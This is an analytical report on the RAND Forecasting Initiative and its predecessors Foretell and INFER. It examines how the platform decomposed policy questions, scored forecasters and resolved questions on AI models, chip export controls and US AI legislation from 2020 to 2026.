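# The RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions on AI progress, chips and policy, 2020 to 2026

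## Foretell and INFER, 2020 to 2023: turning large policy questions into forecasts

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) was a public website where people gave probabilities for questions about technology, geopolitics and policy. Some questions covered AI models, computer chips and export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, ran the site in its last years and used the combined forecasts in its own research. The programme has since closed, but a read-only archive records 409 published questions and 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people.

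RAND was the third institution to host the platform. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started it in early 2020 as a pilot project called Foretell. In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger programme, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Adam Russell, chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), told Foretell's forecasters about the change in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022). ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory with Department of Defense funding, ran INFER together with Cultivate Labs, the company that had built the platform and operated it to the end. The seed money came from a foundation grant of $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant,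 and Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* dates the award to September 2021. INFER became RFI in February 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024).

### How a crowd forecast works

Each question had a set of possible answers, a closing date and resolution criteria, which were written rules on what would count as each answer and which source would be used to determine it. Forecasters gave every answer a probability and added a rationale of a few sentences. The platform combined everyone's probabilities into a crowd forecast for each answer. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the crowd forecast began as a plain mean, and the operators meant to move over time to methods that gave more weight to people with better records. The staff had sole discretion over which answer was correct.

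Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. For *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) interviewed some of the top one or two per cent of Foretell's forecasters. They started with how often similar things had happened before, adjusted for the case at hand, and then revised their forecasts regularly, mostly in small steps. None of those interviewed was a specialist in the subjects of the questions. Nuño Sempere, a programmer who held first place at the time, updated about once a week and considered a change of five to ten percentage points large.

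### From scenarios to metrics and back

A method like this needs questions with checkable answers, but most of the questions officials face don't have them. For example, whether the United States and China are heading for a technological cold war matters a great deal to export policy, but nobody can look up the answer on a given date. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes CSET's way around this problem, adapted from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's proposal to ask clusters of small questions that together bear on a big one. Tetlock's team had won ACE, a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

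The work starts with scenarios, short descriptions of how the world might look in three to seven years. CSET built four scenarios for the chip industry from two unknowns, whether China would keep its access to foreign chips and whether it would keep its access to foreign chipmaking machines. If the United States and its allies tighten controls on neither, China keeps importing chips while it builds its own industry. If they tighten controls only on the machines, China's new factories stall and the country stays dependent on imported chips, which its rivals could use as leverage later. If they restrict only the chips, China heavily subsidizes domestic production using foreign equipment. If they restrict both, China loses access to advanced chips altogether and the world's supply chains split in two.

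The two unknowns are the predictors, the nearer developments that would push events towards one scenario or another. Since nobody can observe "access" directly, CSET chose metrics for it. For access to chips, it chose total Chinese chip imports, US chip exports to China, and changes in chip export policy. For access to machines, it chose four metrics, including the share of revenue that the five largest equipment makers earn from Chinese customers. CSET could then ask the crowd a question about each metric.

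To read the answers back into the scenarios, Page and colleagues asked how far the crowd expected a metric to stray from its past course. They called this the trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's confidence interval

Their example is trade between the United States and China. The crowd expected $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure, which is the gap divided by that width, was 0.9. Actual trade in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection, a smaller gap, but the interval was only $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. Dividing by the interval's width lets an analyst compare volatile series with steady ones, and series in different units, such as dollars and visas. For the predictor "increasing U.S.-China tensions", Page and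 colleagues averaged the departures for four measures (trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Japanese air force sorties against Chinese aircraft) and got 0.6. Giving trade more weight raised the average to 0.8.

The method is weakest at the next step, from predictors to scenarios, which Page and colleagues declined to quantify. They wrote that a second round of weighting would magnify the errors of the first without adding insight. Instead, they marked which predictors supported each of three scenarios for 2025 and judged by eye that the two with rising US–China tensions were the most likely. Their caution was sensible. If the five predictors are added up, each counted as positive or negative according to the direction a scenario calls for, the third scenario, in which tensions *subside* and the AI industry booms, scores highest by far, at 4.3. The two they favoured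 score 1.0 and −4.3. In the first year of the pandemic, the crowd expected remote jobs for software engineers to depart from trend by 5.2, and that one metric accounts for nearly all of this result. The headline finding therefore depended on three researchers' sense of what matters, to which the crowd did not contribute.

Another difficulty with the chip scenarios is that a fall in Chinese chip imports could mean either that export controls are working or that Chinese factories have become good enough to replace foreign suppliers. An official would want to respond to these in opposite ways, but could not tell them apart from the import figures alone.

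### One question in full: US chip exports to China in 2022

The archive still has the 2022 question for one of the seven metrics, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor …* (2021). Foretell opened the question on 20 April 2021, and INFER closed it on 1 January 2023, after 72 people had made 606 forecasts. The resolution criteria named customs code 8542, the heading for integrated circuits, in the United Nations' Comtrade database. The staff resolved it in August 2023.

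The usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the rest).

| Exports in 2022 | Final crowd forecast | Came true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $8.5 billion | 7% | No | 0.0049 |
| $8.5 to $10 billion | 71% | Yes | 0.0841 |
| $10 to $11.5 billion | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
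| $11.5 to $13 billion | 6% | No | 0.0036 |
| More than $13 billion | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The sum is about 0.12. A perfect forecast scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores 2. Putting 20% on each of the five answers would have scored 0.80, so the crowd did well.

However, that accurate final forecast dates from the last days of 2022, when monthly figures were already available for most of the year. Forecasting early in a period is a harder test, and Foretell had run one on the same metric. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor …* (2020) covered January to June 2021 and closed to forecasts on 1 March, two months into that period. The crowd thought $4.5 to $5.1 billion was the most likely range and gave only 11% to the correct one, more than $5.7 billion. Its Brier score works out at 1.02, worse than the know-nothing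 forecast's 0.80. The later question also drew nearly eight times as many forecasts, so timing may not explain the whole difference, but an official deciding on export controls in early 2021 would have had only the earlier, less accurate forecast to use.

Even a correct forecast may have been of limited use. Code 8542 lumps cheap controller chips together with the advanced processors that the export debate was about. Comtrade also records no US export when an American company designs chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships to China. CSET's other metric, total Chinese imports, would include those chips. But neither metric would show whether China was still getting the most advanced chips, which is what the scenarios depend on.

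### How the platform scored its forecasters

Individual scores took some account of timing. Only a forecaster's last forecast of each day counted. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes how *Good Judgment Open*, a public platform on the same Cultivate Labs software, also scored every day and carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. On a question open for about 620 days, a good guess in the final week could therefore do little for the score of someone who had been wrong for a year and a half. In *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) still thought the software's accuracy score gave timing too little weight.

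Another problem is that dollar ranges have an order, which the plain Brier score ignores. Putting 15% on the range next to the true one adds the same penalty as putting 15% on the farthest range. Neither INFER's FAQ nor the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) mentions a special rule for such answers. The ACE tournament had one, and swiftsam posted the code for it in *ordinal brier scoring* (2014). The rule splits the list of ranges in two at each boundary and scores each split as a yes-or-no question, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones. The crowd's final forecast for 2022 scores an average of 0.03 over the four splits, compared with 0.30 for a forecast spread evenly across the ranges.

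Ranking people by raw Brier scores is unfair because some choose easy questions. The leaderboards therefore used the relative Brier score, which Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, define as the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, so a negative score is better than the crowd's. Foretell summed these differences across all the questions a person had answered, and the totals could grow large. In 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, that three-person team finished with −3.259, while the pro forecasters the platform had picked for their track records had −0.267.

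Sempere was one of the three, so he was criticising a scoring system under which he had done well. He and Lawsen point out that adding up scores rewards people for taking part. Their proof compares a forecaster's score with the average of everyone's individual scores, which is slightly different from the score of the crowd forecast. Suppose one person says 20% and another 60%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.72, with an average of 0.40. A third person who knows nothing and copies the mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.32, which is 0.08 better than the average. If the event does happen, the copyist is again 0.08 better. Copying the crowd is therefore always at least as good as not taking part. Sempere and Lawsen add that people who copy rarely come back to update their forecasts, so the crowd forecast responds slowly to news.

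They also proved that the scoring rule was not "proper", meaning that an honest probability did not always earn the best expected score. This can happen when questions close early. For example, a question might run for up to a hundred days on an event that has an even chance of happening on the first evening and no chance after that. If the event happens, the question closes and the first day determines the whole score. Otherwise, the first day counts for only a hundredth of the score, and the forecaster can enter 0% for the other ninety-nine days. The honest forecast for the first day is 50%, but 99% has the best expected score. Early closing was normal on the platform. A question on whether Congress would pass a tax credit for chip manufacturing before 1 January 2023 closed on 28 July 2022, according to a list of scores from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It is hard to know how many forecasters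 noticed the loophole or used it.

### New controls on Chinese chipmakers, and a panel that disagreed

Foretell also used policy changes as metrics. In December 2020 it opened a question on how many Chinese chipmakers Washington would newly restrict during 2021, which is archived as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to …* (2020). The question covered five companies, including the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and left out SMIC and Fujian Jinhua because Washington had recently acted against them. A company would count if the Federal Register recorded its addition to the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign firms), or if the press reported that the department had told the industry its military end-user rules applied to the company.

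When forecasting stopped on 1 April 2021, nine months before the period ended, the crowd put 64% on none of the five, 21% on one and 15% on two or more. The correct answer was none, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.67 for an even spread. But the question was narrow. According to its background text, the United States can restrict technologies as well as companies. A sweeping new rule on a type of machine, with no company named, would have left the answer at zero, so the 64% was not a forecast of a quiet year for export controls.

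Michael Page then tried to tie the forecasts more closely to the arguments that people in government have. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) reports a case study on the future of relations between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Page interviewed people from the military, industry and academia, and used their answers to choose 19 metrics, which 17 experts and 382 Foretell users forecast. Ten of the experts expected relations to improve over five years and seven did not. If the two groups also differed on a metric, that might be why they disagreed about the larger question, and the crowd could act as a third party.

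The camps differed significantly on three metrics, and the crowd's forecasts were closer to the less optimistic camp's on all three. For instance, the optimists expected the department's yearly contracts with the five largest technology companies to reach $1.9 billion by mid-2024, while the other camp and the crowd both expected $1.4 billion.

This is weak evidence that the crowd has good judgment. With 19 metrics and 17 experts, chance alone could well produce about one significant difference. The crowd could also keep updating its forecasts after the experts had answered, and on start-up funding it probably benefited from new figures that the experts had not seen. Page also had no outcomes to check, since many of the forecasts ran to 2023 or 2024. The more interesting result is a disagreement about cause and effect. Nearly half of the optimists thought that a stronger American technology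 sector would improve relations with the military, and none of the others agreed. Even a perfect forecast of the sector's revenue would not settle that disagreement.

### INFER: questions from inside the government

Foretell's researchers had mostly devised the scenarios themselves. Russell announced that under INFER, US policymakers would define the questions. The staff worked with the government offices that wanted the forecasts on what they called strategic question decomposition, which meant breaking an issue with a horizon of ten years or more into nearer events that a crowd could forecast. CSET had used the same procedure, but INFER involved these offices from the start. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) lists American competitiveness in AI, microelectronics and the global AI race among the topics for 2022.

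The crowd also changed. INFER counted more than 33,000 forecasts and more than 900 active forecasters in its first season, but its 86 paid pro forecasters made nearly 20,000 of those forecasts. The crowd forecasts that stakeholders received were therefore largely the work of a small selected group. This is not necessarily a fault, since by INFER's figures the pros were clearly more accurate than the site's average.

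INFER also asked about particular AI products. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, it opened a question on whether GPT-5 would be released to the public by the end of the year, now on the site as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model …* (2023). To count, the model had to be a true successor to GPT-4, not an update such as a "GPT-4.5", and be available to anyone, free or by subscription. Within a week, a forecaster asked whether a release by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, would count, and the staff said it would. The question drew 988 forecasts from 176 people, compared with an average of 219 forecasts from 60 people for the site's older questions.

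INFER's crowd put the chance of a GPT-5 release at 2.27% in its final forecast, and no release came by the deadline. GPT-5 reached the public on 7 August 2025, the date on which the forecasting site Metaculus resolved lbiii's (2024) question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* INFER's crowd scored about 0.001, close to perfect, but the year was nearly over and little uncertainty remained. The forecasters' scores were also close together. One forecaster beat the crowd on this question by 0.000163, according to a page of scores from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The 2.27% probably came from forecasts that people had made earlier in the year and never updated.

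## RAND takes over in 2024: who chose the questions and who answered them

The handover took most of 2024. In February RAND formed a partnership with Cultivate Labs to rebrand INFER. The site kept its old name for some months, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) page *About INFER* describes RAND as leading the platform in that period, with support from Cultivate Labs. RAND launched the platform under the RFI name in September, according to RFI's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). Besides keeping the software running, Cultivate Labs supplied its own method for dividing a topic into questions, and in 2025 enquiries about the paid forecasting programme went to a Cultivate Labs address.

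The program's purpose also changed. INFER's founders had hoped to extend it to classified government sites, and its stated mission was to improve the government's own forecasting. In the September version of its announcement, the RAND Forecasting Initiative put RAND's research first and said that predictions from RAND analysts and outsiders would supplement RAND's usual methods. RAND also wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. By May 2025, RAND (2025) was calling it a "methods center" within the Global and Emerging Risks division, which studies AI and biological threats.

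### From a broad worry to a database count

Requests came from RAND researchers and the policymakers they supported, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's FAQ, updated in September 2024. The staff worked out what the requester wanted to know and then broke it into parts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes three levels, starting with the strategic issue. The second level consists of drivers, the forces that directly influence the issue, and the third consists of signals, the metrics or events that show which way a driver is moving. The staff wrote forecast questions about the signals. This method derives from CSET's but has no separate level for scenarios.

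In May 2024, a US government office asked how far the country should go on investing in Open RAN, a set of open standards meant to let mobile networks combine equipment from different makers. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER explores the future of Open RAN* (2024), Washington had committed $1.5 billion over ten years, and many policymakers hoped the technology would loosen the Chinese company Huawei's hold on the world's networks. A more easily checked question on the site that season asked whether Huawei would sell Open RAN equipment, or announce plans to, before 2027. Forecasters put the chance at 26%. The answer matters because open standards would do less to weaken Huawei if Huawei supplied the equipment. The office still had to decide how much that forecast should affect its view of the $1.5 billion investment.

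Another request came from RAND's Information Warfare Research Team, which was studying the effect of Russian propaganda in Europe, particularly on Germany's 2025 election. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's matching question, *How many German-language disinformation cases originating in pro-Kremlin media will there be*, covered the year from 1 October 2024. The staff chose a European Union database, EUvsDisinfo, as the resolution source and told forecasters which filters to set on its website. They also supplied the counts for the four previous years: 78, 82, 14 and 67. The crowd's final forecast put 78% on the range of 70 to 79, which was correct, and its Brier score works out at about 0.07.

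That is a very good forecast, but of something only loosely connected to the team's concern. A count of cases does not show whether any voter believed them. Cases fell from 82 to 14 in the first full year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when Russian propaganda seems unlikely to have collapsed. More plausibly, EU staff in Brussels changed how they found and logged cases, which would mean the crowd was partly forecasting the staff's working habits. The resolution criteria were also loosely worded. They mention cases "discussing Germany", but the filter selects by language, so a German-language article about Ukraine would count and a Russian-language article about Germany would not.

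Forecasters who noticed a problem like this could send the staff a clarification request from the question page. The staff also tried to prevent disputes. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) specified that a rule would count if it took effect by the deadline, even if enforcement came later.

The staff asked forecasters to return to open questions several times a month. Subscribers received monthly summaries, and alerts when the crowd forecast changed notably, usually once or twice a month. Government stakeholders received frequent reports that included forecasters' rationales, which the staff gave as their reason for forbidding rationales written by ChatGPT. The staff could also recombine the forecasts on an issue into a dashboard, a report or an index. As at CSET, this last step depended on judgment,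 and the staff relied on managers, analysts and subject experts to say how the forecasts fitted together.

### Who did the asking

When INFER began, its leaders said that policymakers would define the questions, but under RAND policymakers defined only some of them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative listed five collaborations for late 2024. Four were with RAND's own research projects, on Russian disinformation, Chinese lithography machines (the tools that print circuit patterns on silicon), African security, and pandemics caused by bioengineering. The pandemic questions were not due to open until 2025. The fifth, on security hotspots around the world, was for a US government stakeholder that RAND did not name.

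The questions on Africa show how far removed officials could be from the drafting. Marie Jones, who asked for the forecasts, was co-director of RFI and also published on Africa for RAND. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Helping RAND Researchers Bring Focus to Africa’s Security Issues* (2024), Jones explains that RFI staff and RAND's Africa team wrote the questions together. Jones justified the topic by pointing to the research agenda of the Director of National Intelligence's office and to programmes at the Defense and State departments. Officials were the intended readers of the commentaries that RAND planned to write. The questions reflected what researchers believed officials needed, which may have been a good guess, rather than what officials had asked for.

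Counting projects probably understates the government's share, though. A list of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions from the 2024 season has 31 under international diplomacy and 18 under Iran, compared with four under artificial intelligence and two under microelectronics. A single government request could produce many questions, as in 2023, when an unnamed government office asked for a series on US diplomatic missions. The offices stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official argued over the wording or simply named a topic.

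The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed a new intelligence forecasting programme in *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration taking office in 2025. The memo suggested RFI as one of two possible homes for the programme. Officials from bodies such as the National Security Council would help to write the programme's questions. The memo criticised earlier government tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy, and the German database count has the same weakness.

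RAND documented the 2024 questions and the crowd's answers well, but it mostly described the forecasts' use in policy as something still to come. The African forecasts were to inform later commentaries, and the lithography forecasts were to help inform policy proposals for keeping the United States in the lead in AI.

### The crowd, RAND's staff and the paid forecasters

By 19 December 2024, people in 66 countries had made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. These figures include January, before RAND took over. INFER had counted more than 33,000 forecasts in its first season, so activity had not yet increased under RAND. Questions received about 263 forecasts on average, but the number varied widely. At a time when 122 people had made 332 forecasts on whether Vladimir Putin would cease to be president of Russia, only 33 people had made 72 forecasts on whether Russian mercenaries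 would deploy to an additional African country, such as Togo.

Anyone could apply to join, even without a background in the subjects. RAND's own staff began forecasting in September 2024, though staff and crowd already overlapped. Lennart Heim, who studied the computing power behind advanced AI at RAND from January 2024, was also a pro forecaster and had started on Foretell, as Heim recounts in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. Jordan Despanie went from pro forecaster to RAND fellow, and told RAND in another interview that INFER had been a place to practise writing for government readers. This overlap is good for the quality of the forecasts, but it complicates the comparison the lithography team was planning between the crowd and RAND's analysts, because some people could belong to both groups.

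RFI used pro forecasters to make sure that priority questions got regular attention. It had 50 of them in 2024; the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* records that INFER's 2022 programme started with 100. Most earned their places through past results on the platform. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, RFI reserves a few places for outsiders who either rank in the top 50 on a similar site or specialise in a priority topic. The specialists need no forecasting experience. Metaculus and RAND also offered a one-year pro position as a prize in a student tournament that began in October 2025.

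A pro received $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work, or $20 to $25 an hour. Fifty pros working all year would have cost $120,000 in stipends. Pros had to forecast at least every two weeks and preferably weekly, write careful rationales, and watch for questions that were short of forecasts or about to close. The staff assigned them monthly topics based on stakeholders' priorities and invited them to meetings with subject experts.

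RAND also hired six of the pros as adjuncts. In this new role, they mentored teams of RAND staff and worked with them on research while continuing to forecast. One of the six, Scott Eastman, expected the pros to gain subject knowledge and the researchers to become better forecasters.

### How one RAND analyst took questions apart

Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score in an RFI tournament that ran from May to September, probably in 2025, judging by its questions. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Matveyenko describes starting, as Foretell's best forecasters had, with the base rate, meaning how things had gone in the past. A mentor had advised using the base rate as the first forecast and adjusting it later. But on questions with little data, Matveyenko at first used only the most recent months or a seasonal average, until other forecasters pointed out that this was not a true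 base rate.

The next step depended on the question. For the number of measles cases, Matveyenko looked at structural causes such as policy and exposure, then ran statistical models, including SARIMAX, which projects a series forward from its past values and seasonal pattern and can take in outside factors. Matveyenko often combined the results of several methods to get a steadier estimate. A mayoral election with ranked-choice voting instead needed a model of where a losing candidate's votes would go in each round, based on earlier elections and polls that had simulated the transfers.

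Where data came out on a regular schedule, Matveyenko updated the forecast after each release. Matveyenko revised other forecasts every week or two, or monthly if the subject had dropped out of the news. When new information seemed to justify a jump from 20% to 80%, Matveyenko might move only to 40% at first.

That habit can worsen a forecaster's score. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.64 for each day it stands, compared with 0.32 for a forecast of 80%. Moving slowly helps only if the forecaster's first reactions to news tend to be exaggerated. Matveyenko thought they were, and the tournament result suggests that the caution did no great harm. Chris Adams, a colleague who produced the tournament's best rationale in September, had the opposite problem and sometimes scored worse because of too little confidence in a correct view.

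Matveyenko also complained that the training concentrated on yes-or-no questions. Many participants struggled with questions that had five possible answers, unsure whether to treat each as one forecast or several. RFI used five ranges for many of its numerical questions, including the German one.

### How much better were the pros?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that the pros consistently beat the crowd in the 2024 season. Its evidence is a chart of the pro team's relative Brier score, added up as each question resolved. The line trends downwards, which means the pros' lead grew.

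RAND had picked most of these forecasters because they were accurate, so they were expected to do well. Their results are still evidence of skill, because the 2024 questions were new and forecasters who had merely been lucky in earlier seasons should have fallen back towards the average. The chart cannot show whether the stipend, the training or the meetings with experts made anyone better. To test that, RAND would have needed a comparison group of equally strong forecasters outside the programme.

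Some of the pros' advantage may also have come from diligence. Daily scoring rewarded them for updating their forecasts, while a casual visitor's forecast could go months without a change. A person of ordinary judgment who checked the news every week might well have beaten a crowd of such visitors. This hardly matters to a government office that wants up-to-date forecasts, but it matters more to anyone who takes the chart as proof of unusual insight.

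In another respect the comparison is probably unfair to the pros, because their own forecasts were part of the crowd forecast. Suppose half the forecasters on a question are pros who say 80%, the other half say 50%, and the event happens. The crowd forecast is 65%. The pros score 0.08 and the crowd 0.245, a difference of 0.165, but the other forecasters score 0.50, so the pros' lead over them is 0.42. The larger the pros' share of the forecasts, the more the comparison understates their lead over the other forecasters.

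Giving the pros' forecasts more weight would make sense if they were reliably better. In September 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative still described weighting forecasts by track record as a step to take over time, as INFER had in 2022.

The size of the total is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both how many questions resolved and how far ahead the pros were on each, and it combines every subject. The 2024 list had far more questions on diplomacy and Iran than on AI and microelectronics, so the line would still have gone down even if the pros had been no better than anyone else at forecasting AI.

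## The AI questions of 2024 to 2026: export controls, legislation and frontier models

From 2024 on, RFI seems to have asked more about what the US government would do about AI than about the technology itself. It appears to have asked few questions about what AI models could do or the computing power used to train them. AI was still a regular topic on the site. By September 2024, one forecaster had answered 21 questions on it, according to the leaderboard on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

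### Model capabilities and computing power

In October 2024, RFI asked whether a Chinese language model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within twelve months. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The resolution criteria in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) defined a Chinese organisation as one with its headquarters or most of its language-model work in mainland China, or with at least half its ownership there. The staff gave Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples.

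Each forecast covered the twelve months after it was made and expired after 30 days. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists, for instance, a forecast made on 31 October 2024 that ran to 31 October 2025 but expired on 30 November 2024. The expiry rule should have kept out the kind of old forecasts that probably distorted the crowd's figure for GPT-5.

The crowd put the chance at 28% on 31 October and 24% on 22 November, and its final forecast was 30%. The question closed on 23 January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 ranked third. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, was not among the staff's examples. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.98, about twice the 0.50 a forecaster would have scored by giving each answer 50%.

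Events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The miss looks worse because the event took only fifteen weeks. At a steady rate, a 30% chance over twelve months is only about a 10% chance over that period. Neglect doesn't explain the miss, since the question drew 88 forecasters, compared with an average of 57 for questions in their first six months, and the participants were more accurate than the site's average. But even from a correct forecast, an official would have learned only that voters liked a Chinese model's answers, not how many chips the developer had needed.

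A question from September 2025 came closer to that. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 arithmetic operations before 1 June 2027. It had separate answers for American and other developers, and both could come true. The largest known model at the time, xAI's Grok 4, had taken an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, half the threshold. The background text cited a 2022 study that found training compute had doubled about every six months over the previous decade, with slower growth for the newest large models. Even at one doubling in twenty months, an American developer would just about have met the deadline. The answer for other countries was probably harder to forecast. It also mattered more to export policy, because the United States uses chip controls to keep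 China from getting this kind of computing power.

Developers often keep such figures secret. If a developer published nothing, the staff would use an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, even if Epoch AI labelled it speculative. The platform closed ten months before the deadline, so the question ended without an answer unless a model had crossed the threshold before then.

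### New export controls in 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's summary, 18 close allies were largely exempt, China and Russia could expect refusals, and all other countries had quotas. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. These controls applied to models whose developers keep the weights private and whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

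That spring, RFI asked whether the government would go further before the end of the year. Under the resolution criteria in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, any one of three measures would count if it took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025:

- restrictions on advanced AI chips beyond those of 13 January;
- specific controls on cloud access, which lets a foreign company use American chips without importing them;
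- an "expansion or modification" of the January controls on model weights.

The measure also had to apply broadly rather than to a single country or entity, although a worldwide control with exceptions would qualify. Almost no measure aimed only at China would have counted, whereas Foretell's 2020 question covered only named Chinese chipmakers.

Much of what the government did that year was aimed at China alone. In April, Fortune (2025) reported, Nvidia revealed that it would need a licence to keep selling its H20 processor to Chinese customers. This was before the question's period began, and it concerned one country. In May, the Trump administration dropped the January rule just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement later. It also warned the public about letting American chips train Chinese models, but the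 warning imposed no new restriction. Fortune (2025) also relayed a report that the administration had then stopped makers of chip design software from selling to China without a licence. Design software was not among the three technologies in the question, and the measure again applied only to China.

Later measures instead favoured exports. In July, Nvidia announced it had approval to resume H20 sales to China, according to the background text of a prediction market question, *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* In October, the Commerce Department set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. RFI resolved its question as No.

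The answer would also have been No if the administration had kept the January rule and added nothing to it. Someone who saw only the question and its outcome might conclude that export controls had not changed in 2025, although the administration had abandoned the broadest US rule on AI exports. A Yes would have been just as hard to interpret, since it could have meant a small change to the controls on weights or a worldwide ban on renting out chips. Separate answers for tighter, looser and unchanged controls would at least have shown the direction of any change, and separate questions on chips, cloud access and weights would have shown where forecasters expected action. If action in each of those three areas were equally likely and independent, a 55% chance of action in at least one would imply a 23% chance in each.

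The withdrawal of the January rule also made the wording harder to apply. For chips, only restrictions "beyond" that rule counted. By the autumn the government was enforcing no such rule, so a replacement half as strict would have tightened controls but might still have resolved as No. For weights, the word "modification" could have led to the opposite mistake. If the department had formally repealed the controls, a forecaster could have argued that the repeal was a modification and so resolved as Yes, despite the words "new or expanded" in the title. The dispute did not arise, because the department had still not completed the formal withdrawal when RFI reviewed the matter in November.

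The crowd's forecasts changed a great deal over the year. The site showed forecasters how far the crowd had moved since their own last forecast, so earlier figures can be worked out from later ones. A *Forecasted Questions* page from 11 December implies 55% for Yes on 9 May, and one from 5 December implies 56% on 31 July.

| Date in 2025 | Crowd forecast for Yes | Brier score, given that the answer was No |
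|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 55% | 0.61 |
| 31 July | 56% | 0.63 |
| 5 December | 10% | 0.02 |
| Final forecast | 5% | 0.005 |

The final forecast was nearly perfect, but the forecasts from May and July scored worse than the 0.50 an even split would have received. If the crowd forecast fell in a straight line from the end of July to 5 December, its average daily score from 9 May to the end of the year was about 0.35, roughly seventy times the final score.

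The passage of time without a new rule could explain nearly all of the fall. Suppose that the chance was 56% on 31 July, and that a rule was equally likely to arrive on each of the remaining 153 days if none had come before. With 26 days left and still no rule, the chance would be 1 − 0.44^(26/153), or 13%. On 11 December, with 20 days left, it would be 10%, the same as the crowd's figure.

It is harder to explain why the forecast did not fall earlier. By the same reasoning, it should have dropped from 55% on 9 May to about 40% by the end of July, but it was still at 56%, more than two months after the administration had dropped the January rule. Forecasters may have believed that the promised replacement was coming, or many may not have returned to update. An official who consulted the crowd that summer would have seen a forecast that new controls were slightly more likely than not.

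BIS changed its AI export controls again on 13 January 2026, two weeks after the question's deadline. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology policy memo on this and other recent changes, described the controls' desired end state and how to measure their success as still unresolved. Forecasts of whether controls will expand are of limited help to officials who have not decided what the controls should achieve.

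### A federal AI law before 2026

In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, RFI also asked whether the United States would enact a law that "substantively regulates or authorizes regulation of" AI before 1 January 2026. Both houses of Congress had to pass the bill, and either the president had to sign it or Congress had to override a veto. The text had to mention AI explicitly, target its capabilities, processes or risks, and create binding requirements, such as safety standards, bans on particular uses, or compliance rules with someone to enforce them. Executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, general privacy laws, research funding and committees to study AI would not count.

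The hardest case was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which both houses of Congress had already passed. The act prohibits publishing AI-generated intimate images without the subject's consent, and a ban on one harmful use of AI closely resembles the "prohibited uses" in the criteria. The staff excluded the act in the background text, saying that it dealt with publishing content and not with AI systems or their development. Without that exclusion, forecasters could reasonably have argued that the question would resolve as Yes once the president signed the act.

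The question's title was also broader than its criteria. A law directing an agency to write AI rules, but setting none itself, would "authorize regulation" but might not create any binding requirement when it passed. The staff reserved the right to decide such cases according to the "spirit" of substantive regulation, so forecasters had to predict how the staff would interpret a law as well as what Congress would do.

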